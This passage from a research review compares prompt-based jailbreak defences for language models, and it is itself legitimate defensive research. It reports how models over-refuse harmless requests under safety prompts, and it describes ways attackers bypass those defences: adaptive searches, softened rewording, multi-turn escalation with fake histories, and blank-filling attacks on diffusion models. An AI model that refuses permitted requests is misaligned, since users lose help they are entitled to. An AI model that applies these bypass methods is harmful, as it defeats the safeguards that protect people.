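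The researchers also compared two versions of Vicuna-7B. The one limited to about 4,000 tokens of text lost 23 points on AlpacaEval, and the one that accepts 16,000 lost 11. On VicunaEval the losses were much closer, at 22.5 and 20 points. A 500-word prompt fits easily within either limit, so the 4,000-token version did not run out of room. It may just be worse at handling a long preamble before a short question.

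### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Summaries and everyday questions give a model little reason to refuse. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 harmless requests that share vocabulary with harmful ones, 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), another puts violence in a safe setting such as a video game, and others ask for definitions, historical facts or public information. The set also has 200 harmful requests, most of them made by changing a few words of a harmless one. For example, killing a Python process becomes killing a person, and a model that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one of the two wrong.

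The researchers classified every answer by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal might warn that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggest ways to pass the time.

They tested Meta's largest Llama-2 chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, each with and without a safety prompt supplied by the developer.

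| Model | Harmless requests refused in full | Harmless requests refused in part | Harmful requests answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 without a prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Llama-2 with its default prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Mistral without a prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64.0% |
| Mistral with its safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |

The Llama-2 prompt did much more harm than good on this test. It added 60 outright refusals of harmless requests, and the model already answered no harmful request in full without it. The Mistral prompt added 43 full or partial refusals of harmless requests but stopped 121 harmful answers. The difference in how much safety training the two models had seems to have mattered more than the prompts themselves. However, none of the requests used a jailbreak, so the test does not measure any protection the Llama-2 prompt gave against disguised requests.

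The default Llama-2 prompt, reproduced on the model page *Llama 2 13B chat AWQ*, instructs the model to give safe help, free of "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". If a question makes no sense, the model is supposed to explain why instead of answering. This second instruction may be why Llama-2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon on the grounds that the question was not meaningful, since it answered readily when the prompt was removed.

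After an early version of the XSTest paper and other complaints, Meta stopped recommending its prompt as the default. Mistral, by contrast, created its safety prompt after Röttger and colleagues had shown the company what its model would do without one, and added a note that the plain model was intentionally unmoderated. Röttger and colleagues concluded that system prompts were a crude way to steer these models. Even with the safety prompt, Mistral's model refused to justify discrimination against some groups but justified it against others when the requests were nearly identical.

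### What the first tests of the two defences missed

Zhang and colleagues ran the 250 harmless requests through all seven of their models. The table gives the share refused without and then with each defence.

| Model | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.2% → 27.6% | 17.2% → 24.0% |
| GPT-4 | 17.2% → 20.4% | 17.2% → 24.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 42.8% → 71.2% | 42.8% → 35.6% |
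| Vicuna-13B | 8.4% → 46.8% | 8.4% → 38.4% |
| Vicuna-33B | 9.6% → 41.6% | 9.6% → 23.6% |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 35.6% → 79.6% | 35.6% → 56.0% |
| Llama-2-13B chat | 36.4% → 72.8% | 36.4% → 52.8% |
| Average | 23.9% → 51.4% | 23.9% → 36.3% |

On average, the self-reminder more than doubled refusals of harmless requests, while goal prioritisation raised them by about half. In this study, the longer goal-prioritisation prompt led to fewer successful attacks and fewer false refusals than the self-reminder, probably because of its harmless example and written analysis.

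GPT-4 was the exception, refusing more under goal prioritisation than under the self-reminder, but by only nine requests out of 250. Vicuna-7B was unusual too, because it refused less with goal prioritisation than with no defence. Goal prioritisation also protected it the least of the models, so the prompt may have disrupted its refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

The ordinary benchmarks showed almost no sign of this over-refusal. Vicuna-13B's AlpacaEval win rate stayed at 84.0% when goal prioritisation was added, but its refusals on XSTest rose from 8.4% to 38.4%. Xie and colleagues saw no pattern of side effects in ChatGPT's summaries and translations, and point out that such tasks do not elicit potentially harmful responses. For the same reason, these tasks could not reveal over-refusal, since a model is very unlikely to refuse to translate a news article, with or without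 a safety prompt.

A refusal rate also doesn't show when the self-reminder makes ChatGPT pad an answer with talk of its responsibilities, because the response counts as full compliance if it still answers the question.

As with attack success rates, the percentages depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues, apparently using ChatGPT to classify the answers, found that undefended GPT-4 refused 17.2% of the harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues read the answers themselves and counted 6.4% as full refusals and 2.0% as partial ones. A search for stock phrases gave 13.2%, partly because it flagged a helpful reply about a dead hamster that began with an apology.

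### Newer models

Testing for over-refusal has since become routine. According to Bocconi University's *Tackling exaggerated safety large language models*, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have used XSTest on their own models. Mia and colleagues used it in September 2026 to measure how the prompts affect helpfulness, false refusals and computing on two small open models. In their table, refusals include partial ones, and answer quality is the average of GPT-5-mini's scores for the relevance, quality and helpfulness of answers to the 250 harmless requests.

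| Model | Defence | Harmless requests refused | Answer quality | Response time | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 2.4% | 76.4% | 72.4 s | 2,286 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Self-reminder | 4.8% | 81.6% | 67.4 s | 2,281 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Goal prioritisation | 7.2% | 69.6% | 70.6 s | 2,952 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 8.0% | 76.0% | 13.6 s | 298 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-reminder | 22.0% | 75.3% | 14.7 s | 321 |
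| Llama-3.1-8B | Goal prioritisation | 17.6% | 63.2% | 14.3 s | 1,035 |

Without either defence, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen refuse much less often than the Llama-2 chat models did. The self-reminder still caused 35 extra refusals on Llama-3.1-8B, and goal prioritisation caused 24. On Qwen, the self-reminder caused six and goal prioritisation caused twelve, so which defence causes more refusals again depends on the model.

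On Llama-3.1-8B, the extra refusals gave little protection against undisguised requests. The self-reminder prevented only about one harmful answer in 200, and goal prioritisation about five in 200. The case for using either prompt on this model therefore depends almost entirely on how well it stops jailbreaks.

Goal prioritisation did worse on answer quality, however. It lowered scores by about seven points on Qwen and 13 on Llama, whereas the self-reminder left them almost unchanged on Llama and raised them by five points on Qwen. The self-reminder's Llama result is hard to explain, because the model's average helpfulness score rose slightly, from 65.2% to 66.5%, even though it refused 14% more of the harmless requests. Many of the refusals may have been partial ones that still contained an answer, or GPT-5-mini may have scored caution favourably, so the quality score is not a reliable measure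 of how often a model refuses.

Mia and colleagues also combine security, answer quality and efficiency into one score with equal weights. On Qwen, the self-reminder ranked first among 16 defences and the undefended model. On Llama, the undefended model ranked second, ahead of both 2023 prompts. But the security part of the score uses only XSTest's undisguised requests, while the prompts are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The prompts would probably have done better in a ranking that included the jailbreak results.

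### Time and tokens

For most developers, the extra computing is a smaller problem than lost helpfulness or false refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, both prompts added about a second or less to a response that took 13.6 seconds. The self-reminder may not have caused the delay measured with it, because the extra time came from running the agent's tools, which the reminder had no obvious reason to slow down. The model wrote its final answer slightly faster with the reminder than without it. On Qwen, responses were slightly faster with either prompt. By comparison, SmoothLLM, a defence that runs the model on several altered copies of each request, took 825 seconds on Qwen.

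Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so a longer prompt makes each request more expensive. Goal prioritisation added about 740 tokens to each request on Llama, more than tripling the total, and about 670 on Qwen, an increase of 29%. The percentage is lower on Qwen because it already uses many tokens to reason before it answers. The proportional increase would be largest for a service that gives short answers to short questions.

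The self-reminder added only 23 tokens on Llama. Its figure for Qwen may be wrong, because Mia and colleagues list the same token counts for another defence.

Response time rises much less than token use because a model can process the words of a prompt together but must write its answer one token at a time. In goal prioritisation, the written analysis is therefore more likely to slow a reply than the long template. Zhang and colleagues concede that the analysis adds slightly to decoding, though in their examples it is only a sentence or two long.

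### Counting harms and refusals

Suppose that 1% of the requests to a service are harmful. A safety prompt lowers the attack success rate (ASR) on those requests by 20 percentage points and raises refusals of all the others by five. For every 10,000 requests:

harmful answers prevented = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 20

harmless requests wrongly refused = 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 495

The service refuses about 25 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents, because harmless requests are far more common. This happens even though the prompt's effect on harmful requests is four times as large, in percentage points, as its effect on harmless ones. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, the ratio would be about 250 to one.

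Whether 25 to one is a good trade depends on what the harmful answers contain. It is a poor trade if they are mostly crude jokes, but if even one of the 20 would have given someone working instructions for a serious attack, making 495 people rephrase a question seems a minor inconvenience. Röttger and colleagues similarly argue that over-refusal limits a model's usefulness but does not obviously cause harm itself, so some of it may be worth accepting. That is less true of a service where people disclose suicidal thoughts, because a refusal there can be dangerous.

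The five-point rise is just as uncertain as the severity. A developer might take it from XSTest, but XSTest's requests are written to provoke refusals, and the developer's traffic would contain few like them. If such requests made up 2% of the harmless traffic and the prompt had no effect on the rest, the number wrongly refused would drop from 495 to about ten, fewer than the harmful answers prevented. With the 14-point rise that Mia and colleagues measured for the self-reminder on Llama-3.1-8B, the number wrongly refused would be about 28.

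Estimates of Llama-2's false refusal rate vary widely, apparently with the mix of requests. A comment on the LessWrong post *Llama we doing this again* quotes Meta's estimate of about 0.05% on its helpfulness data. The post's author did not believe that any model could be so accurate. The commenter replied that the figure applied only to that data, which would make it consistent with the 38% that Röttger and colleagues found on XSTest.

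The estimated benefit needs the same adjustment. A 20-percentage-point fall in the success rate is plausible for jailbreaks that often succeed, but many harmful requests are undisguised, and a well-trained model refuses nearly all of those without the prompt. If only a quarter of the harmful requests were jailbreaks and the prompt made no difference to the others, it would prevent five harmful answers per 10,000 requests instead of 20.

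XSTest can still help a developer who looks at its ten types separately. Röttger and colleagues regard some of them as contrived, and these can distort a model's total. Of GPT-4's 16 outright refusals, 13 concerned private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Mistral's safety prompt caused no refusals of questions about history or definitions, but with it the model refused seven of the 25 requests with a safe setting, such as a game or a film, up from none without it. The prompt would hardly have affected a history tutor built on that model, but it might have made a guide to video games much less useful.

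## How are these defences bypassed?

A safety prompt adds refusals and uses more tokens, so it is worth using only if it still works once attackers respond to it. The original papers tested this with only six handwritten attacks in total. Later attackers have looked for stronger wording, spread a request over a conversation, and exploited models that generate text differently.

### Wording that outweighs the prompt

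A safety prompt is only text, so an attacker can look for other text that overrides it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports that some of the earliest protective prompts told a model that web browsing was switched off, and attackers soon learned to write that it was switched on.

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences of several kinds. In the automated attacks, a program generated texts, scored how well each one worked and used the scores to produce better ones. The attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

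Two of the 12 defences were prompts designed to counter prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special tokens and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model does not lose track of it. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The benchmark's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, but an adaptive search raised it above 95% for both defences.

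People also broke these defences in an online competition with more than 500 participants, making 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. These are counts rather than success rates, so they do not show which defence was harder to beat.

One injection succeeded despite the repeated user request by presenting the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Stressing the user's request does not help against this, because obeying the attacker looks like part of fulfilling the request.

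The team also tested robust prompt optimisation (RPO), a jailbreak defence whose wording comes from an automatic search. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, a gradient-based attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. Another attack, which trained a language model to write better jailbreaks, succeeded 98% of the time. One of its successful jailbreaks was a readable request for help with a spy thriller.

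Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with these three prompt defences and those that worked without them. The prompts blocked a fixed set of inputs, but the same general approaches still worked.

### Does this apply to the two 2023 defences?

Nasr and colleagues tested neither self-reminders nor goal prioritisation, so their results are only indirect evidence about either. The closest comparison is RPO, which also adds text to stop users from obtaining harmful answers. Because RPO's text was optimised against known attacks and a handwritten reminder is not, there is little reason to expect the reminder to withstand a search that defeated RPO.

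Prompt Sandwiching looks more like a self-reminder, since both put trusted text after the untrusted text. But it restates a task instead of warning against harm, and it protects the user from a third party, so its failure is weaker evidence about jailbreaks.

The inference is weakest for goal prioritisation, which makes the model write an analysis before it answers, because none of the three prompts does this. An attack would have to succeed despite that analysis or corrupt it. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking still succeeded 85% of the time against a goal-prioritisation prompt, which suggests that attackers can do this on reasoning models. A search aimed at the complete prompt would probably succeed often, but the tests on other defences cannot show how often or how much work it would take.

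If an automated search fails to bypass a defence, people may still succeed. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

### Wording that hides the harm

Some attacks make the request look harmless instead of trying to override the defensive prompt. In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) had the target model itself reword a harmful question in milder terms until it answered one version. With up to 25 attempts per question and no added defence, this worked for 81.0% of 390 forbidden questions on GPT-3.5 and 85.4% on GPT-4. Takemoto reports that the attack success rate remained high when Xie and colleagues' self-reminder was added. Self-reminders and goal prioritisation both depend on the model recognising the harm, and Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording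 can sometimes prevent this.

Rewording may change the meaning of the attacker's question. Takemoto limited this by starting again from the original question after every five rewordings. An answer to the softened question may still be less useful to the attacker than an answer to the original.

### Requests spread over several turns

Because the self-reminder wraps each message separately, an attacker may get past it by splitting a request across several messages. It did poorly against Li and colleagues' multistep attack for extracting email addresses.

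The main attack in *Break Me If You Can* builds towards a harmful request over several turns, using the model's earlier output. Across 11 models, its average attack success rate was 94.7% without a defence and 56.8% with a prompt that the paper calls goal prioritisation.

That prompt is much shorter than Zhang and colleagues' template. It lists safety above helpfulness, gives the higher goal priority in any conflict and includes three short examples, but it has no instruction to write an analysis. Leaving out the analysis roughly tripled the ASR in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so their full template might have done better here.

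The average also hides very large differences between models. The table gives the ASR for six of them.

| Model | No defence | Priority prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.6% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.3% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.5% | 66.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 100% | 87.6% |

The ASR also stayed above 85% on GPT-4o. *Break Me If You Can* attributes the split to differences in how model families follow instructions. This partly agrees with Zhang and colleagues' view that stronger models make better use of a detailed defence, but GPT-4o is much stronger than Llama-3.1-8B and did worse. Some feature of the newer models' training may matter more than their general ability, but the experiment does not identify that feature.

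Smaller differences in these results deserve little weight, because the paper's figures do not always agree. It reports an average of 52.1% for the priority prompt on these six models, but the six figures average 42.5%. Its undefended ASR for DeepSeek-V3 is 88.3% in one place and 98.9% in another. Such errors are far too small to explain the gap between 11% and 88%. The judging also seems sound, because human reviewers confirmed 94.2% of a sample of 120 answers that the automatic judges had counted as successes.

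*Break Me If You Can* argues that all the existing defences it tested work turn by turn, so they cannot, even in principle, detect where a conversation is heading. This is fair for a separate classifier that receives one message at a time, but too strong for a system prompt, which the model processes together with the whole conversation. The low figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 show that a model can refuse this attack when the only defence is added text.

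The priority prompt prevented about 40% of the successes of the main attack, which is multi-turn. This is about the same as for the single-turn attacks PAIR (40%) and TAP (37%). Against two other multi-turn attacks, it prevented only 24% and 28%. Spreading a request over several turns seems to help some attacks get past the prompt, but it doesn't work reliably.

If the model refuses the opening request, the attack in *Break Me If You Can* can supply a fake record of earlier turns, as Li and colleagues' attack did. This record may also weaken example-based defences. A prompt with a sample refusal lowered the average attack success rate only to 82.6%, which the paper attributes to the fake exchange coming after the sample.

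The paper's own defence tracks the whole conversation and measures how close it has come to known harmful requests. On GPT-5.1 it caught 76% of the attacks, with a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. When the attack mixed in small talk about topics like cooking and travel, its success rate under this defence rose from 26% to 43%, but it needed about twice as many queries.

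### Models that fill in blanks

Most chat models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, using the text on both sides of each blank. A user can therefore give it a form to complete or a passage with words missing.

Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Behind the Mask*, turned this feature into a jailbreak called DIJA, which follows a harmful request with a partly blank text for the model to complete. Neither a self-reminder nor RPO significantly reduced its success. The attack works without disguising the harmful request.

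Wen and colleagues explain that the model cannot change the words already in place and must fill the blanks to match them. It also fills many blanks at once, which gives it less chance to stop partway. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' finding about the first words of an answer. A reminder that works mainly by making the model likely to open with a refusal will do little when the attacker has already fixed parts of the answer.

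A newer attack, described in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It makes the partly blank text from another model's harmful answer. On HarmBench, the ASR was 69.5% to 72.0% on three diffusion models with the self-reminder. Without it, the ASR was about 76% on three of the four models attacked. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the ASR was higher with the reminder on all three models. On a third test set, StrongREJECT, the attack was no less effective with the reminder.

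Despite these failures, *Beyond the Prompt* shows that reminders do have some effect on diffusion models. It tested the self-reminder against nine attacks on these models. The table gives the ASR without and then with the reminder for five of the attacks, and the average for all nine.

| Attack | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 13.89% → 2.78% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| PAIR, which revises a request repeatedly | 100.00% → 25.00% | 96.11% → 6.11% |
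| ReNeLLM, which nests a request in another task | 100.00% → 50.56% | 100.00% → 8.89% |
| PAD, which interferes with the filling-in process | 67.22% → 30.56% | 39.44% → 17.22% |
| DIJA, which supplies a partly blank text | 97.14% → 94.86% | 94.29% → 89.14% |
| Average of all nine attacks | 63.29% → 28.41% | 44.27% → 13.86% |

With DIJA excluded, the reminder cut the average attack success rate on LLaDA-8B from 59% to 20%, a reduction of about two thirds, which is close to its original result on ChatGPT. It also halved the success rate of PAD, another attack specific to diffusion models. The reminder is therefore weak against DIJA's blank-filling method, not against attacks on diffusion models in general.

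*Beyond the Prompt* also found that LLaDA's hidden states at the blank positions could be used to detect harm before the model had filled any of the blanks. A simple classifier trained on those states lowered DIJA's ASR to 6.29%. The model had evidently processed information about the harm, but the reminder did not make it refuse.

This attack does not apply to ordinary left-to-right models. A developer using a diffusion model could stop users from inserting blanks, but that would remove some of the editing and form-filling that make these models attractive.

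### Trying again

An attacker can also repeat an attempt that failed. Zhang and colleagues' complete prompt let through 3.6% of attempts on ChatGPT. If each attempt had the same chance *p* of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 3.6% success rate per attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.964²⁰, or about 52%. The attacker would need 63 attempts for a 90% chance of success. To reach the same chance, the attacker would need seven attempts against the self-reminder, which let through 28.1% in the same test, and three against a model with no defence, where the rate was 66.4%.

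Real attempts are not independent. The 3.6% is an average over 1,000 combinations of a jailbreak and a question, and some combinations are far more likely to succeed than others. In an extreme case, the average would still be 3.6% if 36 combinations always worked and the other 964 never did, but repeating a failed combination would be pointless.

Repetition alone achieves little when the model refuses a question consistently. Takemoto sent each forbidden question to GPT-3.5 up to 25 times, without a jailbreak or a defence, and 34.4% of the questions got at least one answer. The results varied widely by category, with answers to 29 of the 30 questions about political lobbying and none of the 30 about fraud.

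Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. With the same limit of 25 attempts, Takemoto's rewording method got answers to 20 of the 30 fraud questions. In a test of its own detector, *Beyond the Prompt* gave an attacking program the detector's score after each attempt. The share of harmful goals the program achieved rose with the number of rounds, reaching 11% after nine.

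The 52% figure is therefore too high for an attacker who repeats a hopeless request and may be too low for one who adapts.

### Is it worth slowing attackers down?

Defenders can reply that a safeguard need not be unbreakable to be useful. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested (detectors are separate classifiers that screen requests or answers), but still thought detectors could block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. They do not say this about prompts, though the same reasoning applies. Many people who try a jailbreak will only copy one they have found, and in Mia and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B, each of the two 2023 defences stopped about four fifths of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

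The near-total success rate of adaptive attacks also doesn't measure how much effort they take. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how easily. They note that GCG, a common gradient-based attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find one short suffix. A casual user will not do that, and a company could notice such traffic on its own service.

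Other attacks need very little effort. Without a defence, the multi-turn attack in *Break Me If You Can* took about eight model calls per success. Even if a safety prompt made such an attack ten times as long, a program could still finish it quickly. Other people can also reuse a successful jailbreak, as they did with the prompts on Jailbreak Chat, so an attacker may have to do the work only once.

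How useful it is to delay an attacker depends on what the attacker could gain. Stopping copied jailbreaks may be enough for a shopping assistant whose worst likely failure is a reply that embarrasses the company. But if a model could give working instructions for a serious attack, one patient attacker matters much more than a hundred casual ones, and a prompt that only slows that person down offers little protection.

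## Do optimised prompts or training work better than a handwritten instruction?

A few researchers wrote the self-reminder and the goal-prioritisation prompt by hand, whereas attackers can use programs that try thousands of wordings. A defender can run a similar search for better protective text. A defender with access to the model's parameters can also train the model to follow a ranking of goals, so the prompt needs less explanation. Both options take far more work than writing a sentence.

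### Searching for a defensive text

Two groups proposed similar searches in early 2024. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) introduced robust prompt optimisation (RPO), which finds a 20-token suffix to place after the user's message. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced prompt adversarial tuning (PAT), which finds a 15-token prefix to place before the message.

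Defensive text optimised against one fixed jailbreak might stop only that jailbreak. RPO and PAT therefore alternate between improving an attack against the current text and improving the text against the new attack. The idea comes from adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs built to make it fail.

Both methods choose a target text and measure how unlikely the model is to produce it:

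loss = −log p(target text | input)

The attacker's target is a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb", and the defender's is a refusal. Minimising either loss makes its target more likely. For example, the defender's loss is about 2.3 (using natural logarithms) if the model gives the refusal a probability of 10%, and about 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

For RPO, let x be a harmful request, A(x) the set of its possible jailbroken versions and d the defensive suffix. The objective is:

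minimise over d: L_safe(x\*, d), where x\* is the version in A(x) with the lowest L_attack(x\*, d)

The program finds the jailbreak that works best against the current suffix, then changes the suffix to make the model refuse that jailbreak.

Zhou and colleagues ran the search on Llama-2-7B with 25 harmful requests and three kinds of attack: GCG's searched suffixes, PAIR's repeated rewriting and handwritten prompts from Jailbreak Chat. At each step, the program used the model's gradients to list promising token replacements, tried a sample of them and kept the best. Every 50 steps, it also updated the GCG and PAIR attacks and selected the jailbreak with the lowest attacker loss. The full 500 steps took a few hours.

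PAT also includes harmless requests in its objective. Let h be a harmful request, b a harmless one, a the attacker's text and d the defensive prefix. The program alternates between two updates:

choose a to minimise −log p(eager opening | d, h, a)

choose d to minimise α × [−log p(normal answer | d, b)] + (1 − α) × [−log p(refusal | d, h, a)]

The weight α, between zero and one, sets how much ordinary answers count. Mo and colleagues found that a smaller α lowered the attack success rate (ASR) but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Lengthening the prefix brought the ASR close to zero, but too long a prefix could make the model less useful. Xie and colleagues searched automatically for a better reminder, but without a comparable penalty for damaging ordinary answers.

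### How the optimised texts compared with a self-reminder

Mo and colleagues tested PAT and the self-reminder against the same five attacks. They made a separate prefix for each of the two open models. They could not access the parameters of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they made one prefix on two Vicuna models and transferred it to the GPT models. The table gives the average ASR and the score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions with answers marked out of ten.

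| Model | ASR: no defence | ASR: self-reminder | ASR: PAT | MT-Bench: no defence | MT-Bench: self-reminder | MT-Bench: PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 6.75 | 6.60 | 6.78 |
| Vicuna-7B | 70.8% | 70.8% | 1.8% | 6.55 | 6.58 | 6.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.2% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 8.39 | 5.57 | 8.06 |
| GPT-4 | 15.2% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 9.32 | 6.28 | 8.77 |

On Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the self-reminder already stopped most of the attacks, so PAT could lower the ASR by only a few more points. Its advantage in usefulness was larger on the two OpenAI models, where the self-reminder lowered MT-Bench scores by about three points and PAT lowered them by about half a point or less. Xie and colleagues saw a much smaller loss from the self-reminder on standard language tasks.

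The Vicuna row is hard to believe. The self-reminder's ASR exactly matches the undefended figure for all five attacks, which would be very unlikely if the added text had reached the model. Zhang and colleagues found that a self-reminder sharply reduced the success of search-generated suffixes on a Vicuna model of the same size. The row is therefore poor evidence that an optimised prompt can protect a model when a handwritten one can't.

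PAT did better than the self-reminder on encoded requests. When the request was in Base64, attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 32% of the time without a defence, 13% with the self-reminder and 2% with PAT. Mo and colleagues suggest that PAT's prefix carries over better to unusual kinds of text because it is gibberish rather than English, but they did not test this explanation. However, a developer cannot read a gibberish prefix to predict what it will make the model refuse.

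### How well the gains carry over

Zhou and colleagues did not compare RPO with a self-reminder, but they tested the same suffix on two benchmarks. The results for PAIR, one of the attacks used in the search, differ greatly between them:

| Model | ASR on JailbreakBench | ASR on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 50.3% → 32.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 36.3% → 29.4% |
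| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 33.8% → 31.2% |

RPO prevented 88% of the successful PAIR attacks on GPT-4 in one benchmark but about 8% in HarmBench. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker HarmBench results to unfamiliar attacks and requests. PAIR was a familiar attack, so this difference must come from the requests, the judges or the way each benchmark runs the attack. For example, HarmBench includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which the search did not cover. RPO lowered GPT-4's average ASR across six attacks on HarmBench only from 19.2% to 15.7%.

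The suffix also did little against a handwritten jailbreak on Vicuna, reducing its success rate from 79% to 70%. Rephrasing the user's message lowered it to 15%, and adding examples to 41%. Zhou and colleagues think Vicuna's lack of safety training made it less responsive. Running the search on Llama-2 may have mattered too, because that jailbreak never worked on undefended Llama-2 and so would have given the program little to optimise against.

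Zhou and colleagues also argue mathematically that RPO improves robustness even against unseen attackers. But in their formula for that case, the defended model still faces the attacks from the search, and only the undefended model faces the new ones. The argument therefore does not show how well the defence would withstand a new attacker.

Both groups tested adaptive attacks on their own methods. When attackers could optimise against RPO's suffix, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose only from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%, but Nasr and colleagues' searches later defeated RPO almost every time. PAT's original tests showed a larger increase than RPO's. Across four attacks on Vicuna-7B, the average ASR was about 75% without a defence, 2% when the attacker did not know the prefix and 25% when the attacker did. Much of PAT's benefit therefore depends on keeping the prefix secret. Mo and colleagues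 regard resistance to an attacker with full knowledge as an ideal rather than a practical goal.

RPO reduced GPT-3.5's MT-Bench score from 8.32 to 7.81 and Vicuna-13B's from 6.57 to 5.96. The model sometimes mentioned the strange suffix in its answer, mainly when the user's instruction was short. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the suffix only to longer messages, since stronger attacks tend to be long, but this would not protect against short jailbreaks. They report no needless refusals, but neither group used XSTest or a similar test of over-refusal.

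### Choosing a refusal to show the model

A defender can also search among readable texts. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected 220 exchanges in which a model had refused a harmful request. They placed one exchange at a time before a new request and looked for the one that lowered the ASR most. The exchange contains no safety instruction, so the model has only the sample refusal to imitate.

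To avoid testing every exchange on every new model, Helm and colleagues tested them all on 23 models and reused the best ones on others. They gave the new models and the original 23 the same set of prompts, and a separate program converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Each new model then received the exchange that had worked best for the model with the most similar numbers.

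Across 30 target models, the neighbour's exchange cut the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 points for an exchange chosen for another model from the same provider. Both figures come from a check for refusal phrases. When a language model judged the responses instead, the two reductions were almost equal, at 22.1 and 21.2 points.

Matching models to exchanges may not be worth the effort. On 15 models that received all the winning exchanges, matching cut the ASR by 27.6 points, while giving every model the best single exchange cut it by 28.2. Helm and colleagues identified that exchange only after seeing the results, so a developer would still have to run some tests to find it.

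The search scored exchanges only on attack success, and the ones it chose led the models to answer far fewer harmless prompts. The share answered fell from 73% to 41% by the phrase check, or from 68% to 47% by the model judge. On new attacks, the ASR fell by about as much. The models had apparently become more likely to refuse almost any request, which fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation of how safety prompts work. The result also supports including harmless requests in the search, as PAT does.

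### Changing the user's text

Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, evolved a punctuation rule rather than an instruction or example. The rule inserts brackets and other symbols into the user's message before the model receives it, which leaves the words unchanged but interrupts the patterns on which some jailbreaks depend. The program started with 50 random rules, scored them on 230 attacks, and combined and altered the better ones over 105 rounds.

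The same study tested a goal-prioritisation prompt on 33 open models with 22 kinds of jailbreak. A judge scored answers to harmful requests from zero (a refusal or no relevant answer) to ten (full compliance). Answers to harmless questions could also score up to ten, for a full answer.

| Defence | Harmful requests: average score | Harmful requests: scores of 8–10 | Harmful requests: scores of 0–2 | Harmless questions: average score |
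|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 6.1% | 8.62 |
| Goal prioritisation | 5.98 | 54.8% | 31.9% | 5.70 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 50.1% | 8.35 |

Goal prioritisation produced many more refusals but also slightly more answers in the most harmful band. It seems to have turned many partial answers into refusals or full compliance. It also lowered the harmless score by almost three points, a far worse result than in Zhang and colleagues' own tests on strong models.

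The same judge guided AlcaTRAz's search and scored the final test, which favours AlcaTRAz in the comparison. Reš and colleagues did not test random punctuation under the same limits, so the benefit may come from disrupting the text rather than from finding the best places to disrupt it. They tested only fixed attacks, and one that uses a suffix found by random search still had a median score of eight. An attacker who knew the rule could run that search with the punctuation in place.

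### Training a model on both rankings

Zhang and colleagues also built goal prioritisation into training. They fine-tuned Llama-2 base models, which had not received Meta's chat training, on 10,000 harmless requests and 500 harmful ones. They paired each harmful request with a jailbreak that was not used in the test.

Each harmful request appeared with both possible rankings, and the ranking determined the correct answer:

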